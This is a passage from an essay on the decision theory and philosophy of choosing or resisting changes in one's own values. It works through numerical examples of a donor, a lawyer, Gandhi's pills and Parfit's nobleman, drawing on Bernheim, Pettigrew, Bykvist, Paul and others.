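The proof compares leaving now with leaving a year later. When λ is high enough, no future the lawyer could bring about is worth more per year, by her present valuation, than staying as she is. If she planned to leave now, she could instead stay one more year and then follow the same plan. She would gain a year of what she values most and put off everything she values less. The same argument applies the next year, so she never leaves.

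The appendix also considers a temporary ban on one of the actions. If the ban lasts long enough, people adopt the worldview that suits the permitted action, and they keep it after the ban ends. A purely ambitious lawyer with a λ of 0.8 and a δ of 0.9 would certainly do this if a rule kept her out of the profession for the next eleven years. She would rather enjoy the country than spend eleven years resenting it, and she would no longer want to return when the rule ended. Precommitment can therefore change values as well as restrain behavior, so a donor who ties up her money should consider how living with the restriction could change what she wants.

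### Why change can come in stages

The lawyer's choice changes if contentment would also make working at the firm more pleasant. Suppose long hours are worth 9 to a contented person instead of 4, with the other numbers as before. The contented worldview now gives more satisfaction than the ambitious one whatever she does, so it "happiness-dominates" ambition, in Bernheim and colleagues' term. The ambitious lawyer would like to enjoy her work as a contented person does, but if she became fully contented, she would give it up.

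By Proposition 3, she moves part of the way, to a worldview that makes the job more enjoyable but still leads her to keep it. Each later self does the same until the last step, when she becomes wholly contented and leaves. With a λ of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9, the weight she gives to ambition falls from 1 to about 0.73, 0.52 and 0.20 in successive years and then to 0. She works at the firm until the fourth year, when she moves to the country.

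She could go straight to 0.20 and enjoy her work more next year. But with so little ambition left, she would become wholly contented the year after. If she starts at 0.73 instead, she enjoys her work a little less than she could but keeps the job two years longer. From her present point of view, the gradual path is worth 62.0, compared with 61.2 for the larger first step and 60 for leaving at once.

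If a woman gave up her ambition gradually over several years, choosing each step but never announcing a decision, her change would look like drift to an observer. Drift can also be mistaken for choice, since people are good at finding reasons for changes that happened to them.

The lawyer may also be able to choose how open-minded her next self will be. In Proposition 7, people choose both their worldview and their λ, up to some maximum, for the next period. Bernheim and colleagues prove that whenever someone in the lawyer's position chooses a worldview that would keep her at the firm, she also chooses the highest λ available.

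If the lawyer could raise her next self's λ to 0.8, she would immediately cut the weight on ambition to about 0.31, and would then stay at the firm for another 36 years instead of three. Her later selves would give so much weight to their current preference for the firm that they would drop the rest of their ambition only very slowly. The plan is worth 70.3 to her now. By becoming a person who doesn't reconsider, she gets most of the pleasure of contentment without moving to the country.

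### If staying the same is impossible

In Bernheim and colleagues' model, a person can always keep her present worldview for another period, and the proof of Proposition 2 relies on this. The donor doesn't have that option, so the following extension of the model, which is not in their paper, removes it.

Suppose that if the donor lets her values drift, she will come to care mainly about comfort. Her life will then be worth 8 by the values she has drifted to and 0 by her present ones. If she steers towards loyalty to her clinic, her life will be worth 6 by the loyal woman's values and 4 by her present ones. Drifting is then worth (1−λ)·8 = 8−8λ to her, and steering is worth

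$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 6+\lambda\cdot 4=6-2\lambda$$

She steers if λ is above one third. At λ = 0.2, she prefers to drift, by 6.4 to 5.6, because the comfortable woman will be the more satisfied of the two. At λ = 0.6, she prefers to steer, by 4.8 to 3.2.

Attachment to one's values has a different effect when those values can't be kept. If the donor could keep her present sympathy, and her life would then be worth 6 by that standard, she would keep it if λ was above a quarter and let it go otherwise, and she wouldn't steer at any λ above 0. If she can't keep it, anyone in her position with a λ above a third steers. Nearly everyone who would have kept their values if they could therefore influences what replaces them. The exceptions are people with a λ between a quarter and a third, who would have kept their values but would rather drift than choose the clinic.

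Steering also takes effort. If that effort reduces its value by 1, the donor should steer only if λ is above 0.5, and if it reduces its value by 4 or more, she shouldn't steer at any λ. At a λ of 1, the gain before subtracting the effort is 4−0, the same difference in worth by present values that decided the earlier comparison between steering and preservation. A lower λ shrinks the gain here because she would be more satisfied if she drifted. If the clinic would also leave her more satisfied than comfort would, she would steer at any λ, so her present and later opinions conflict only in some cases. Whether the later opinion deserves any weight is a separate question.

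### A series of acceptable steps

The extension assumes that the change happens only once. But a successor who can influence how her own values change may do so, and she will judge the next change partly by values that the donor doesn't hold.

Suppose there is an easygoing worldview between the lawyer's ambition and contentment.

| | Long hours at the firm | Quiet life in the country |
|---|---|---|
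| Ambitious worldview | 6 | 2 |
| Easygoing worldview | 8 | 7 |
| Contented worldview | 4 | 10 |

Let λ be 0.6, and suppose for simplicity that the ambitious lawyer can't mix worldviews. She would not become contented, because that is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 to her and staying ambitious is worth 6. But she would become easygoing and keep her job, which is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8. Once she is easygoing, becoming contented is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 to her and staying easygoing is worth 8, so she becomes contented and moves to the country.

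A naive lawyer makes both moves because she expects each choice to be permanent. Bernheim and colleagues' Proposition 4 covers cases like hers, where each action is the best choice under some worldview, which also gives it a higher value than any other worldview does. In such cases, a naive person always picks a pure worldview, never returns to one she has left, and stops changing after a limited number of steps. She never returns because, judged by the worldview she holds at the time, each switch leaves her more satisfied with her life than she was under the old one. The lawyer's satisfaction rises from 6 to 8 to 10. But she may end up with a worldview that she considered and rejected at the start.

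People may make the same mistake about beliefs. *The Dynamics of Chosen Beliefs* studies agents who choose what to believe by weighing the pleasure of optimism against the harm from bad decisions. They treat each choice as if it were their first and last, and in important areas of life they end up with fragile optimism and lasting insecurity.

A sophisticated lawyer foresees the second step. She expects one year worth 6.8 and then 5.2 every year if she becomes easygoing, compared with 6 every year if she stays ambitious. She therefore refuses the first step unless she discounts next year by half or more, though she would have liked that step if it had been the last.

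Bernheim and colleagues prove a similar result for people who can mix worldviews (Proposition 5). When only the first two worldviews are available and long hours are the better choice under both, their consumer immediately drops the less happy one. Adding a third worldview that leads to a different life can make her keep part of the old one for a very long time. How long depends on how bad the different life is by her original standard. Her remaining ambition restrains her later selves, who would otherwise adopt the third worldview completely.

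### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the best-known example of this problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still effectively be a pacifist, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts, and is then offered the same deal again.

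On reflection, the original Gandhi might be willing to go down to 95% of his reluctance to kill and no further. But the Gandhi at 95% decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable with 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a successor who is 5 points less reluctant, the last one will be willing to kill. Refusing the first pill seems wrong too, because he would be turning down $1 million to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice.

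Alexander's Gandhi behaves like the naive lawyer. To see what foresight would do for him, we can group the pills into offers of five, each of which pays $5 million and lowers his reluctance by 5 points. We assume that, whatever his current level, Gandhi values ending up one step below it at +3, two steps below at −4, and anything lower at less than −4. The offers end if he refuses one.

If there are three offers, we can work backwards from the last. A Gandhi at 90% pacifism accepts the third offer, because it takes him down only one step. The Gandhi at 95% knows this, so he refuses the second offer, which would lead him two steps down to 85%. The original Gandhi can therefore accept the first offer, knowing that he will end at 95%. He gets $5 million and keeps nearly all of his pacifism without taking any precaution.

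A fourth offer reverses the result. The Gandhi at 95% now has three offers ahead of him, as the original Gandhi did before, so he would accept one and stop at 90%. The original Gandhi doesn't want to drop two steps, so he refuses the first offer. In general, he accepts one offer if the number of offers is odd, and none if it is even. There are twenty steps from 100% to 0%, so on the full slope he refuses the $5 million, although he would have been glad to stop at 95%.

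Foresight therefore protects him from becoming a murderer, but it doesn't reliably get him to the level he wants. The alternation between odd and even also depends on everyone knowing exactly how many offers there will be. A person rarely knows how many more chances she will have to revise her values, so she can't plan on the number being odd.

### Fixed stopping points

Alexander's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and give oneself a reason not to pass it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth. Alexander calls such a stopping point a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary place that becomes special because people treat it as the dividing line.

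In the version with numbers, the Gandhi at 95% gains up to 3 by going one step further, so losing his possessions has to be worse for him than a loss of 3, judged by the values he will have when he is tempted. The pills don't change how much he cares about his possessions, since they weaken only his reluctance to kill. A donor has to choose her penalty more carefully. If she expects to lose interest in strangers, she shouldn't rely on a penalty that takes money from strangers. A threat to her reputation or savings would still matter to her if she came to care mainly about comfort.

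A fence can also work without a penalty. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night when he has to work in the morning. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 so do another ten. If he has decided in advance to stop at midnight, he can see his choice as stopping then or probably playing until dawn. Like the smoker's belief about his first cigarette, the belief that playing past midnight probably means playing until dawn supports itself.

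The belief is easier to hold at some points than at others. Midnight is a round number, and Alexander thinks that someone who first considers the matter at 12:01 would find it harder to hold himself to 12:10. Values have few such obvious stopping points. The donor can tell whether she has kept to "I will never give less than a tenth", but not whether she has kept to "I will stay 95% as compassionate as I am now", because she can't observe her own compassion accurately. She will therefore probably need to put the fence around her conduct. That fence limits what she does while her values continue to change, so it works more as precommitment than as steering.

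### Values that their holder will keep

If the donor can't fence off further changes, she needs to steer towards values that their holder won't want to change. A successor with values v will keep them if, for every other set of values w within her reach,

$$U(v,x_v)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,U(w,x_w)+\lambda\,U(v,x_w)$$

Here x_v is what someone with values v would do, x_w is the same for values w, and λ is the successor's own. The left side is the worth of her life as it is, and the right side is the worth to her of changing. If the condition holds, she has no reason to leave v, by the postponement argument. If it fails for some w that would itself last, she will go on changing.

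Suppose that the donor has steered to the clinic and that her later self, now loyal to it, is free to stay or move on. By her loyal values, her own life is worth 6. A life of caring mainly about comfort would be worth 8 by the values she would have after the change, and c by the values she has now. With a λ of 0.5, she stays loyal if 6 is at least 4 + c/2, so c can be at most 4. If c is 5, she still prefers the clinic by her current values, but she will adopt the values that make her prefer comfort.

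This affects whether the donor should steer at all. At a λ of 0.5, the clinic is worth 5 a year to her and drifting is worth 4, so steering gains her 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total gain is 10 if the loyalty lasts, but only 1 if her successor abandons it after a year. If the effort of steering subtracts 3 from her gain, it is worthwhile only in the first case, though the target is the same in both.

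She could also try to make her successor less flexible, as the lawyer did. With a λ of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the loyal woman would stay even if comfort were worth 5 to her, because changing would be worth only 5.6. But inflexibility would also protect any values that the donor acquired by mistake. The condition restricts only what the successor wants for its own sake, so a woman who is devoted to the clinic's patients can still move her money if the clinic starts to treat them badly.

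Stability isn't enough to make a set of values a good target. A woman who cares mainly about comfort also passes the stability test in this example, since no other option would be worth more than 8 to her, but the donor gives her life no value. The donor should choose among the outcomes that would last, after comparing them, and she can aim for something temporary only if she also approves of where it leads. The test also covers only changes that the successor would choose. The successor's loyalty might still fade on its own if she stopped visiting.

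The donor may be tempted to aim for a mixture, keeping some of her sympathy and giving in to some of the pull of comfort. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with little mindset flexibility end up with a pure worldview, which would make mixtures a poor choice for the people most attached to their values. Liu's September 2026 preprint shows that the conjecture is false if there is a compromise that all the worldviews value equally.

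Suppose that a modest monthly gift is worth 0 to the donor under either worldview. Giving away everything she can spare is worth 1 under sympathy and −3 under comfort, and giving nothing is worth −3 under sympathy and 1 under comfort. If she weights the two worldviews equally, either extreme is worth −1 to her, so she makes the modest gift. Converting to a pure worldview would be worth (1−λ)·1 − λ = 1−2λ to her. If λ is above 0.5, this is negative, and Liu proves that she keeps making the modest gift forever, even though someone with either pure worldview would also keep that worldview forever. If each extreme were worth −9 instead of −3 under the opposing worldview, a λ above 0.2 would be enough.

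The compromise can be permanent only if the tie is exact. Liu also proves that if each action is valued most highly by just one pure worldview, people always end up with a pure worldview, however flexible they are. A tiny difference in how sympathy and comfort value the modest gift could therefore eventually undo the compromise, though this could take a very long time. With a λ of 0.75 and a discount factor of 0.9, changing the numbers by up to a thousandth leaves the compromise in place for at least the next 31 years, provided that the altered problem has a consistent solution. The donor is planning for twenty years, so a compromise that would eventually break up could still serve her purpose.

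## Whose values should judge the change

In the model of chosen preferences, mindset flexibility determined how much a later self's opinion counted, and this flexibility was a fact about the person. Philosophers have tried to work out how much that opinion ought to count. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) pointed out that a person's ideas of the good at different times may conflict radically. Prudence then requires some way of choosing between them.

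### The nobleman and his wife

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known hard case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will one day inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Persons and Promises*, 2016). Years later he inherits the land, no longer wants to give it away, and tells her he releases her from the promise.

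Like the donor, the young man expects his values to change whatever he does. He precommits and does not try to influence how his values change. Suppose that by his current values, giving the land away is worth 10 and keeping it is worth 0. By the values he will have when he is older, giving it away is worth 0 and keeping it is worth 8.

### Present values only

The argument for the current-values standard is that a rational choice depends on what the chooser believes and values, and his present values are the only ones he has when he chooses. His later values are then like any other fact about the future, unless he cares about satisfying them. By this standard, the young man compares 10 with 0 and signs.

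In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) worries that people who reason this way can never escape the values they start with. His brother once joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. But the brother presumably wants to enjoy whatever he eats, so his present values give him a reason to learn. The nobleman's ideals are different, because he wants the peasants to have the land for reasons other than his own pleasure. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) observes that people don't hold their ideals on condition that they will go on holding them, and gives the example that he wants to be honest in the future even if he has by then stopped wanting to be.

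Another version of the standard uses the values a person would like to have. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this. On this view, someone who prefers to remain childless, but would rather be a person who prefers parenthood, should have the child. Pettigrew replies that what we want to want can change along with what we want. He also sees no reason to assume that the ordinary desire is the one at fault when the two conflict. This version also doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because the young man is glad to be a socialist and the older man may be just as glad that he is no longer one.

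### The values one will have

The argument for using the later values is that the older man is the one who will own the estates or go without them, and a life is good for someone to the extent that it suits him while he is living it. The young man should therefore go by the older man's values, compare 8 with 0, and not sign the document.

This argument is more convincing for a holiday than for the estates, because the peasants will also have to live with what the young man decides. The second premise is about well-being, and he can accept that keeping the land would be better for his older self while still thinking that the peasants should have it. The donor can likewise accept that her successor would be more comfortable and still object that this comfort doesn't protect any child from malaria.

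Later values can also give the wrong answer when nobody else is involved. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows novelists stop caring about this once they finish. Suppose we judge each moment of her life only by her values at that moment. While she is writing, she doesn't yet have the finished book, and once she has it, she no longer cares about having written it, so writing it never gives her anything she values at the time. But Pettigrew thinks it would plainly be reasonable for her to write it.

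### Changes that nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people facing some choices can't know in advance how much they would value the outcome. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what they are like only by having them, as with tasting durian for the first time. Others are personally transformative, meaning that they change what a person values. Having a child may be both. If the value of parenthood to someone depends partly on what it is like for them, and they can't know that until they are a parent, they can't know its value when they have to decide.

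According to Pettigrew, Paul's solution is to decide solely by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores almost everything that matters about having a child. Someone could avoid the problem just as well by considering only the moral value of each option.

He and several others would instead treat one's own later values as another uncertainty. Suppose that 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10, and that remaining childless is worth 0. For a person with no better evidence, the expected value of parenthood is −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8, so they should narrowly decide against it.

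Paul replies that someone who decides like this is alienated from the choice, because they have let statistics about other people replace their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that they consult the statistics only as evidence of what they themselves will value. Sarah Moss objects instead that rational decisions require knowledge and that such estimates don't amount to it. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but it doesn't follow that a particular man of 35 has a 0.7% chance of dying, since the rate at his age may be quite different. Parents who resemble the person deciding may also differ from parents in general. This is a good reason to look for better evidence, but a person who can't find any still has to decide.

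Paul's difficulty is most serious for anyone who wants to judge by later values, since they have to guess how a life will seem to someone they have not yet become. The donor needs to know much less to apply her present values. She has to predict what the comfortable woman will do with her money, and she can learn a good deal about that from her older colleagues' example.

### Giving every self a say

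Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive for now, and makes decisions on behalf of all of them. An option a is worth

$$V(a)=\sum_s P^a(s)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U^a_{s,i}$$

where s is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop. P is how likely the present self thinks s is if she chooses a, U is how much the self at time i values that outcome, and α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 for each outcome.

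He averages values in this way but not beliefs, because the selves all want their beliefs to be true. A later self can't complain of unfairness if the present self used her best estimate of the facts. The selves share no such aim for their values, at least if there are no correct values for everyone to find, so a later self could complain if her values counted for nothing.

If the older nobleman's values get weight w, signing is worth 10(1−w) and not signing is worth 8w, so the young man should sign if w is below about 56%.

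Pettigrew argues against weighting all selves equally because people would then feel alienated from their decisions and give up their values too easily. Suppose an activist has one past, one present and one future self, and all three would value a reformed society at 4. Without reform, the past and present selves value society at 1, but the activist could learn to approve of it. If the future self would then value it at more than 10, the average for giving up the struggle is above 4. Equal weighting therefore implies that the activist should learn to love the oppression, and Pettigrew considers such conclusions monstrous.

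Pettigrew sets the weights by how closely the selves are connected, an idea he takes from Parfit. Parfit suggested in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. For Pettigrew, a self may deserve more weight because it shares more of the present self's memories and beliefs, made sacrifices that benefit the present self, or has similar values. Only values that bear on the decision count towards similarity.

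Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police, where she would become more conformist, and a job in conservation. Conservation work is worth 6 to each of her past, present and future selves. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves, but 18 to the officer she would become. She should join the police only if the values she would have as an officer get more than a quarter of the total weight.

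The values of past selves can count too. Many philosophers deny this, including Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares a past self to a late grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter and hoped that she would go to university. The granddaughter may surely take that hope into account. By the same reasoning, a woman of 50 who lives on her younger self's savings may give some weight to what that younger self wanted for strangers.

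Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights. By his account, a donor who gives her successors almost no weight is therefore not irrational, and she will decide much as she would by the current-values standard. He differs from the defender of present values mainly in also permitting her to give them more weight, so the two views disagree less than they first appear to.

Pettigrew's similarity rule also raises a problem that he passes over quickly. He considers Fernando, who can now commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will later prefer to leave the money to his children. It would be odd if Fernando had to give way just because his later self cared enormously about the inheritance. Pettigrew answers that a more extreme later self is also less similar, and so gets less weight. But this protects the earlier self's values only if he chooses a rule that makes the weight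 fall fast enough as similarity declines. If the older nobleman has a weight of 40% and values keeping the land at 8, signing wins by 6 to 3.2. If he values keeping it at 40 and his weight falls only to 25%, not signing wins by 10 to 7.5.

### When each path creates its own judge

The older nobleman will hold the same values whether or not the young man signs, but an agent who chooses which values to acquire also determines the values by which she will later judge that choice. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) asks what it is prudent to do in such cases. For example, a philosopher who takes a job in Oxford may come to prefer that life to being a folk fiddler in Sweden, but would have come to prefer fiddling if he had moved to Sweden. A person can also come to prefer the life she didn't choose, as with someone who will wish she were single if she marries and married if she doesn't.

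In his 2007 paper, Bykvist shows that two natural principles about such cases contradict each other. Here is one of his examples applied to marriage, with positive numbers for lives she favours and negative numbers for lives she dislikes.

| | Being unmarried | Being married |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude if she stays unmarried | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitude if she marries | 8 | 6 |

One principle is that a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while leading it. She would favour marriage while married (6) but would not favour being unmarried while unmarried (0). Marriage would therefore be good for her and staying unmarried would not, so staying unmarried can't be the better life. The other principle is that if she would prefer one of two lives whichever she led, that life is better for her. She would prefer being unmarried either way, so staying unmarried must be the better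 life.

Bykvist rejects the second principle. He compares how much she would favour married life if she were married with how much she would favour single life if she were single. These numbers, on the diagonal of the table, are 6 and 0, so by his comparison marrying is better. Once married, she will think that being single would have been even better, but he argues that her opinion of a life she isn't leading doesn't affect how good that life would have been for her. The principle he rejects can also rank three possible lives in a circle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

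Pettigrew agrees that such comparisons are irrelevant. He imagines choosing between two menus. With the first, he takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then he gets the sorbet. With the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, though the chocolate slightly less, and then he gets the chocolate. He will prefer chocolate to sorbet whichever menu he picks, but he should obviously pick the first.

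The donor therefore can't justify steering to the clinic by saying that she will be glad she did, because she might be just as glad to have let herself drift. Harman (2009) examined arguments of this kind in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, and Pettigrew discusses a version of one of her cases. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She would love either child and be equally glad to have had that one, so Bykvist's diagonal gives a tie. Pettigrew also counts her present self, who would much rather have the child without the risk, and concludes that she should wait.

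The diagonal also favours people who are easily pleased. Bykvist reduces this problem by considering only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, which should exclude contentment produced by brainwashing. He also assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and acknowledges that his theory doesn't deal with conflicts over time, such as the donor's.

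Paul and Cass Sunstein have raised a related problem about nudges, which are attempts to influence people's choices without forcing them. A person's later approval may not show that a nudge was legitimate, because, as Pettigrew explains in a later paper, a nudge that changes someone's values may win their approval only by changing them. His alternative test again draws on a person's different selves. A donor who steers her own values is in much the same position as someone who designs a nudge. Her later approval isn't independent evidence that she chose well, because her choice will have produced it.

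### Three responses and two sets of scores

The table gives invented scores for the donor's options, assuming that each option works. A different woman judges each row in the right-hand column. The scores share a common scale, which the donor needs for any comparison of this kind.

| | By her present values | By the values she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation: she keeps her sympathy | 60 | 60 |
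| Steering: she becomes loyal to the clinic | 50 | 80 |
| Acceptance: she comes to care about comfort | 10 | 90 |

Preservation gets the same score from both selves because a donor who keeps her values will judge her life by the same values later. If the later self's weight is w, preservation is worth 60, steering 50 + 30w and acceptance 10 + 80w. Preservation is best if w is below 1/3, steering if w is between 1/3 and 0.8, and acceptance if w is above 0.8. Acceptance beats preservation once w exceeds 0.625, so a donor who gives her later self a weight of 0.7 should prefer steering, then acceptance, then preservation.

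If the weight depends on similarity, as Pettigrew suggests, it differs from row to row. Suppose the loyal woman gets 40% and the comfortable woman, whose values are further from the donor's, gets 15%. Steering is then worth 30 + 32 = 62 and acceptance 8.5 + 13.5 = 22, while preservation is still worth 60. The comfortable woman is the most satisfied of the three, but her weight is too small to make acceptance the best option.

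Preservation might fail, however. If it has only a 50% chance of working, and failure leaves the donor caring about comfort, its scores are 35 and 75, and steering scores higher at every weight. The chance that steering fails doesn't change the 80% mark at which acceptance overtakes it, because a failed attempt leaves her where acceptance would have, apart from the wasted effort.

### Reflection principles

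So far the later self has had a claim on the donor because she will have to live with the result. She might also have a claim because she knows better. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind for belief, called Reflection. If P₁ is how confident someone is today and P₂ how confident they will be tomorrow, then

$$P_1(A\mid P_2(A)=x)=x$$

Someone who is sure that tomorrow they will think there is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday should think so today. If they think they are equally likely to end up at 60% or 70%, their estimate now should be 65%.

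Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, gives a matching principle for desire, with D for how much someone wants a thing:

$$D_1(A\mid D_2(A)=x)=x$$

If you know that tomorrow you will learn something that makes you desperate to visit Hamilton next weekend, you already know that there is a good reason to go, so you should already want to go. Schwarz argues that this principle for desire follows from the matching principle for belief, that you should already believe what you know you will come to believe, provided that the desires change only in response to evidence. If the principle for desire applied to the donor, she should stop caring about strangers at 30.

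Even where the principle holds, it doesn't require people to avoid later regret. In Schwarz's example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 with an even chance of winning $1,000. Through an administrative error, she has a one in 10,000 chance of winning even without a ticket. Later she learns whether she has won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. She should buy one even though, whether she wins or loses, she will later hope that she didn't, since she would then be a dollar better off.

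Reflection fails when the later self doesn't know better. Someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident they are floating in outer space, but they shouldn't now expect to be floating there. Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that the principle is intuitively plausible but faces many apparent counterexamples. According to Pettigrew, Briggs also showed that Reflection follows from the laws of probability for someone who is certain they will change their beliefs only by learning facts and updating on them correctly. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) describes a general consensus that Reflection, as a claim about the authority of one's later self, doesn't apply to people who fall short of this kind of ideal.

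Pettigrew goes further, arguing that Reflection can fail even when both selves are reasonable. Fernando's partner Franklin wants to give to health charities now but expects to prefer educational ones when he retires. He considers both views reasonable and thinks he will make no mistake in changing from one to the other. His later self will be no better informed about which view is right, so he has no duty to adopt that self's view now.

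But disagreement can still be evidence. In an example that Pettigrew borrows from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, ten people in a room judge the same claim. Nine always agree and are right, and nobody can predict who will be the odd one out. You start out 90% confident in your own answer. If you ask one other person, chosen at random, and they disagree, you should drop to 50%, because either of you is equally likely to be the exception. If they agree, you can be certain. Pettigrew suggests imagining the other nine as your future selves. How far you should move towards a later self's view depends on how reliable you think that self is on the matter.

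### Learning and mere alteration

Some changes in a person's values are learning, in the sense that her earlier self would accept them as corrections if she had and understood the information her later self has. Others are mere changes, which may come from habit, tiredness or the company she keeps, and her earlier self would not see them as corrections however well she understood them.

Suppose the donor is 70% confident that strangers have a stronger claim on her money than her own children, and 30% confident of the reverse. Giving to whoever has the stronger claim is worth 100 to her, and giving to the other is worth 40. If she commits the money to strangers now, she can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If she waits and learns the answer, she will get 100. Preventing herself from learning would therefore lose her 18 by her current standards. If what she learns is only 80% reliable, waiting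 is worth 88 and preventing herself from learning loses her 6.

If she will come to favour her children whatever the truth is, waiting is worth only 30 + 28 = 58. Preventing this change gains her 24, less the effort it takes. Resisting the change may be difficult or unpleasant, but it doesn't deprive her of any understanding she would now want.

She may not know whether to expect learning or mere alteration. If the probability of learning is ℓ, leaving herself free to change is worth 58 + 42ℓ, which is better than committing the money only if ℓ is above about 57%.

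A change whose direction the donor can predict is less likely to be learning. Suppose she is 90% sure that by 50 she will be 95% confident in her children's claim, and she thinks this will be because she has understood something. By Reflection, she should already be at least 85% confident in their claim, but she is only 30% confident. She must either raise her confidence now or conclude that most of the change she foresees isn't learning. Pettigrew contrasts Fernando, who knows which way his values will change, with Effie, a 20-year-old who is indifferent to a career in the army. Effie expects to have strong feelings about it at 30, but thinks they are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, so her indifference now is consistent with her learning something by then. The donor's forecast looks more like Fernando's, because she expects to lose her sympathy and doesn't think it is equally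 likely to grow.

This test treats values as opinions that can be more or less correct. Pettigrew doubts that values in general are like this. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratch on his finger, but not that there are enough such facts to settle choices like Aneri's. The donor can apply the test without deciding whether he is right, by asking what she would want if she understood both lives fully. Her colleagues' accounts can help her answer. If a colleague says that he got tired of charity appeals, he is describing alteration. She has less reason to dismiss a colleague who says that he learned what it is to be responsible for a child, because, as Paul would point out, he may be describing something she can't yet understand.

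If values are beliefs about what is good, deliberately steering them is suspect. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that rationality doesn't require Reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates it. Someone who trained herself, without evidence, to believe that clinics matter more than strangers elsewhere might be making that mistake. The donor can reduce the problem by aiming for an attachment that doesn't depend on a false belief. She can love her clinic, as people love their friends, without thinking it is more important than every other clinic.

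The distinction also matters for the nobleman's wife. In Parfit's case, she may have made her promise to a self who no longer exists. If so, the older man can't release her from it. Similarly, Pettigrew says, he can't release his father from a promise made to his mother. But if the older man is almost a different person, the young man had less right to give away land that the older man would inherit. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, treats prudence as partly a moral question about how one should treat one's present and future selves.

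The young man also made the promise too strict. He told his wife to refuse whatever reason the older man gave, so she would have to refuse even if the older man had discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. He could have asked her to refuse unless the older man gave a reason that he, as a young man, would have accepted. She should then still refuse if her husband had merely come to like owning land, but she could listen if he had learned something about the peasants. The donor could give the same instruction to the friend she asks to watch for signs of change.

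## Whether a value can be acquired on purpose

The case for steering assumed an invented 80% chance that the donor can come to take pride in keeping her pledges if she tries. But she can't feel pride just by deciding to, any more than she can decide to find a joke funny.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

Suppose an evil demon will punish you severely unless you value a saucer of mud for its own sake. You seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud, but the threat doesn't make the mud any better. Lang traces this case to Roger Crisp. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *The Strike of the Demon*, called this the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. It troubles philosophers who think that for something to be valuable just means that people have reason to value it, since by that definition the demon could make mud valuable with a threat.

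Persson thinks these philosophers can answer the objection. In his view, many so-called reasons for an attitude are really reasons for wanting or trying to have it, and we can tell which kind a reason is by asking what response it directly justifies when someone reasons from it. You can reason from the demon's threat to looking for a way to come to value mud, but not to valuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* notes that some philosophers treat practical reasons for belief the same way.

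Whoever is right, the donor's calculations show only that pride in keeping pledges would be useful, not that keeping pledges is worth being proud of. She can repeat them and conclude each time that she should acquire the pride, without becoming any prouder.

She would do better to look for reasons of the right kind. If a clinic hires a nurse because the donor has promised the salary for three years, keeping the promise matters to the nurse and the patients, and the donor may come to feel this by thinking about them. Loyalty to the clinic is even easier to support this way, because the patients are worth caring about whether or not her caring is useful. Valuing the mud is hard because she has no reasons of this kind to think about.

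### States that come only as by-products

Jon Elster identified another obstacle in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The chapter *States That Are Essentially By-Products* describes mental and social states that can come about only through actions taken for other ends, because trying to bring them about prevents them. One of his examples is spontaneity, since a man who tries to be spontaneous at a party will watch himself too closely to succeed.

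Pride in keeping pledges may be partly like this. If the donor sent money only to build her pride, she would have little to be proud of. But while she still has her sympathy, she can send the money for the strangers' sake and become proud of her record as a by-product. Loyalty probably works the same way, since a volunteer who keeps checking whether she is growing attached isn't paying much attention to the patients.

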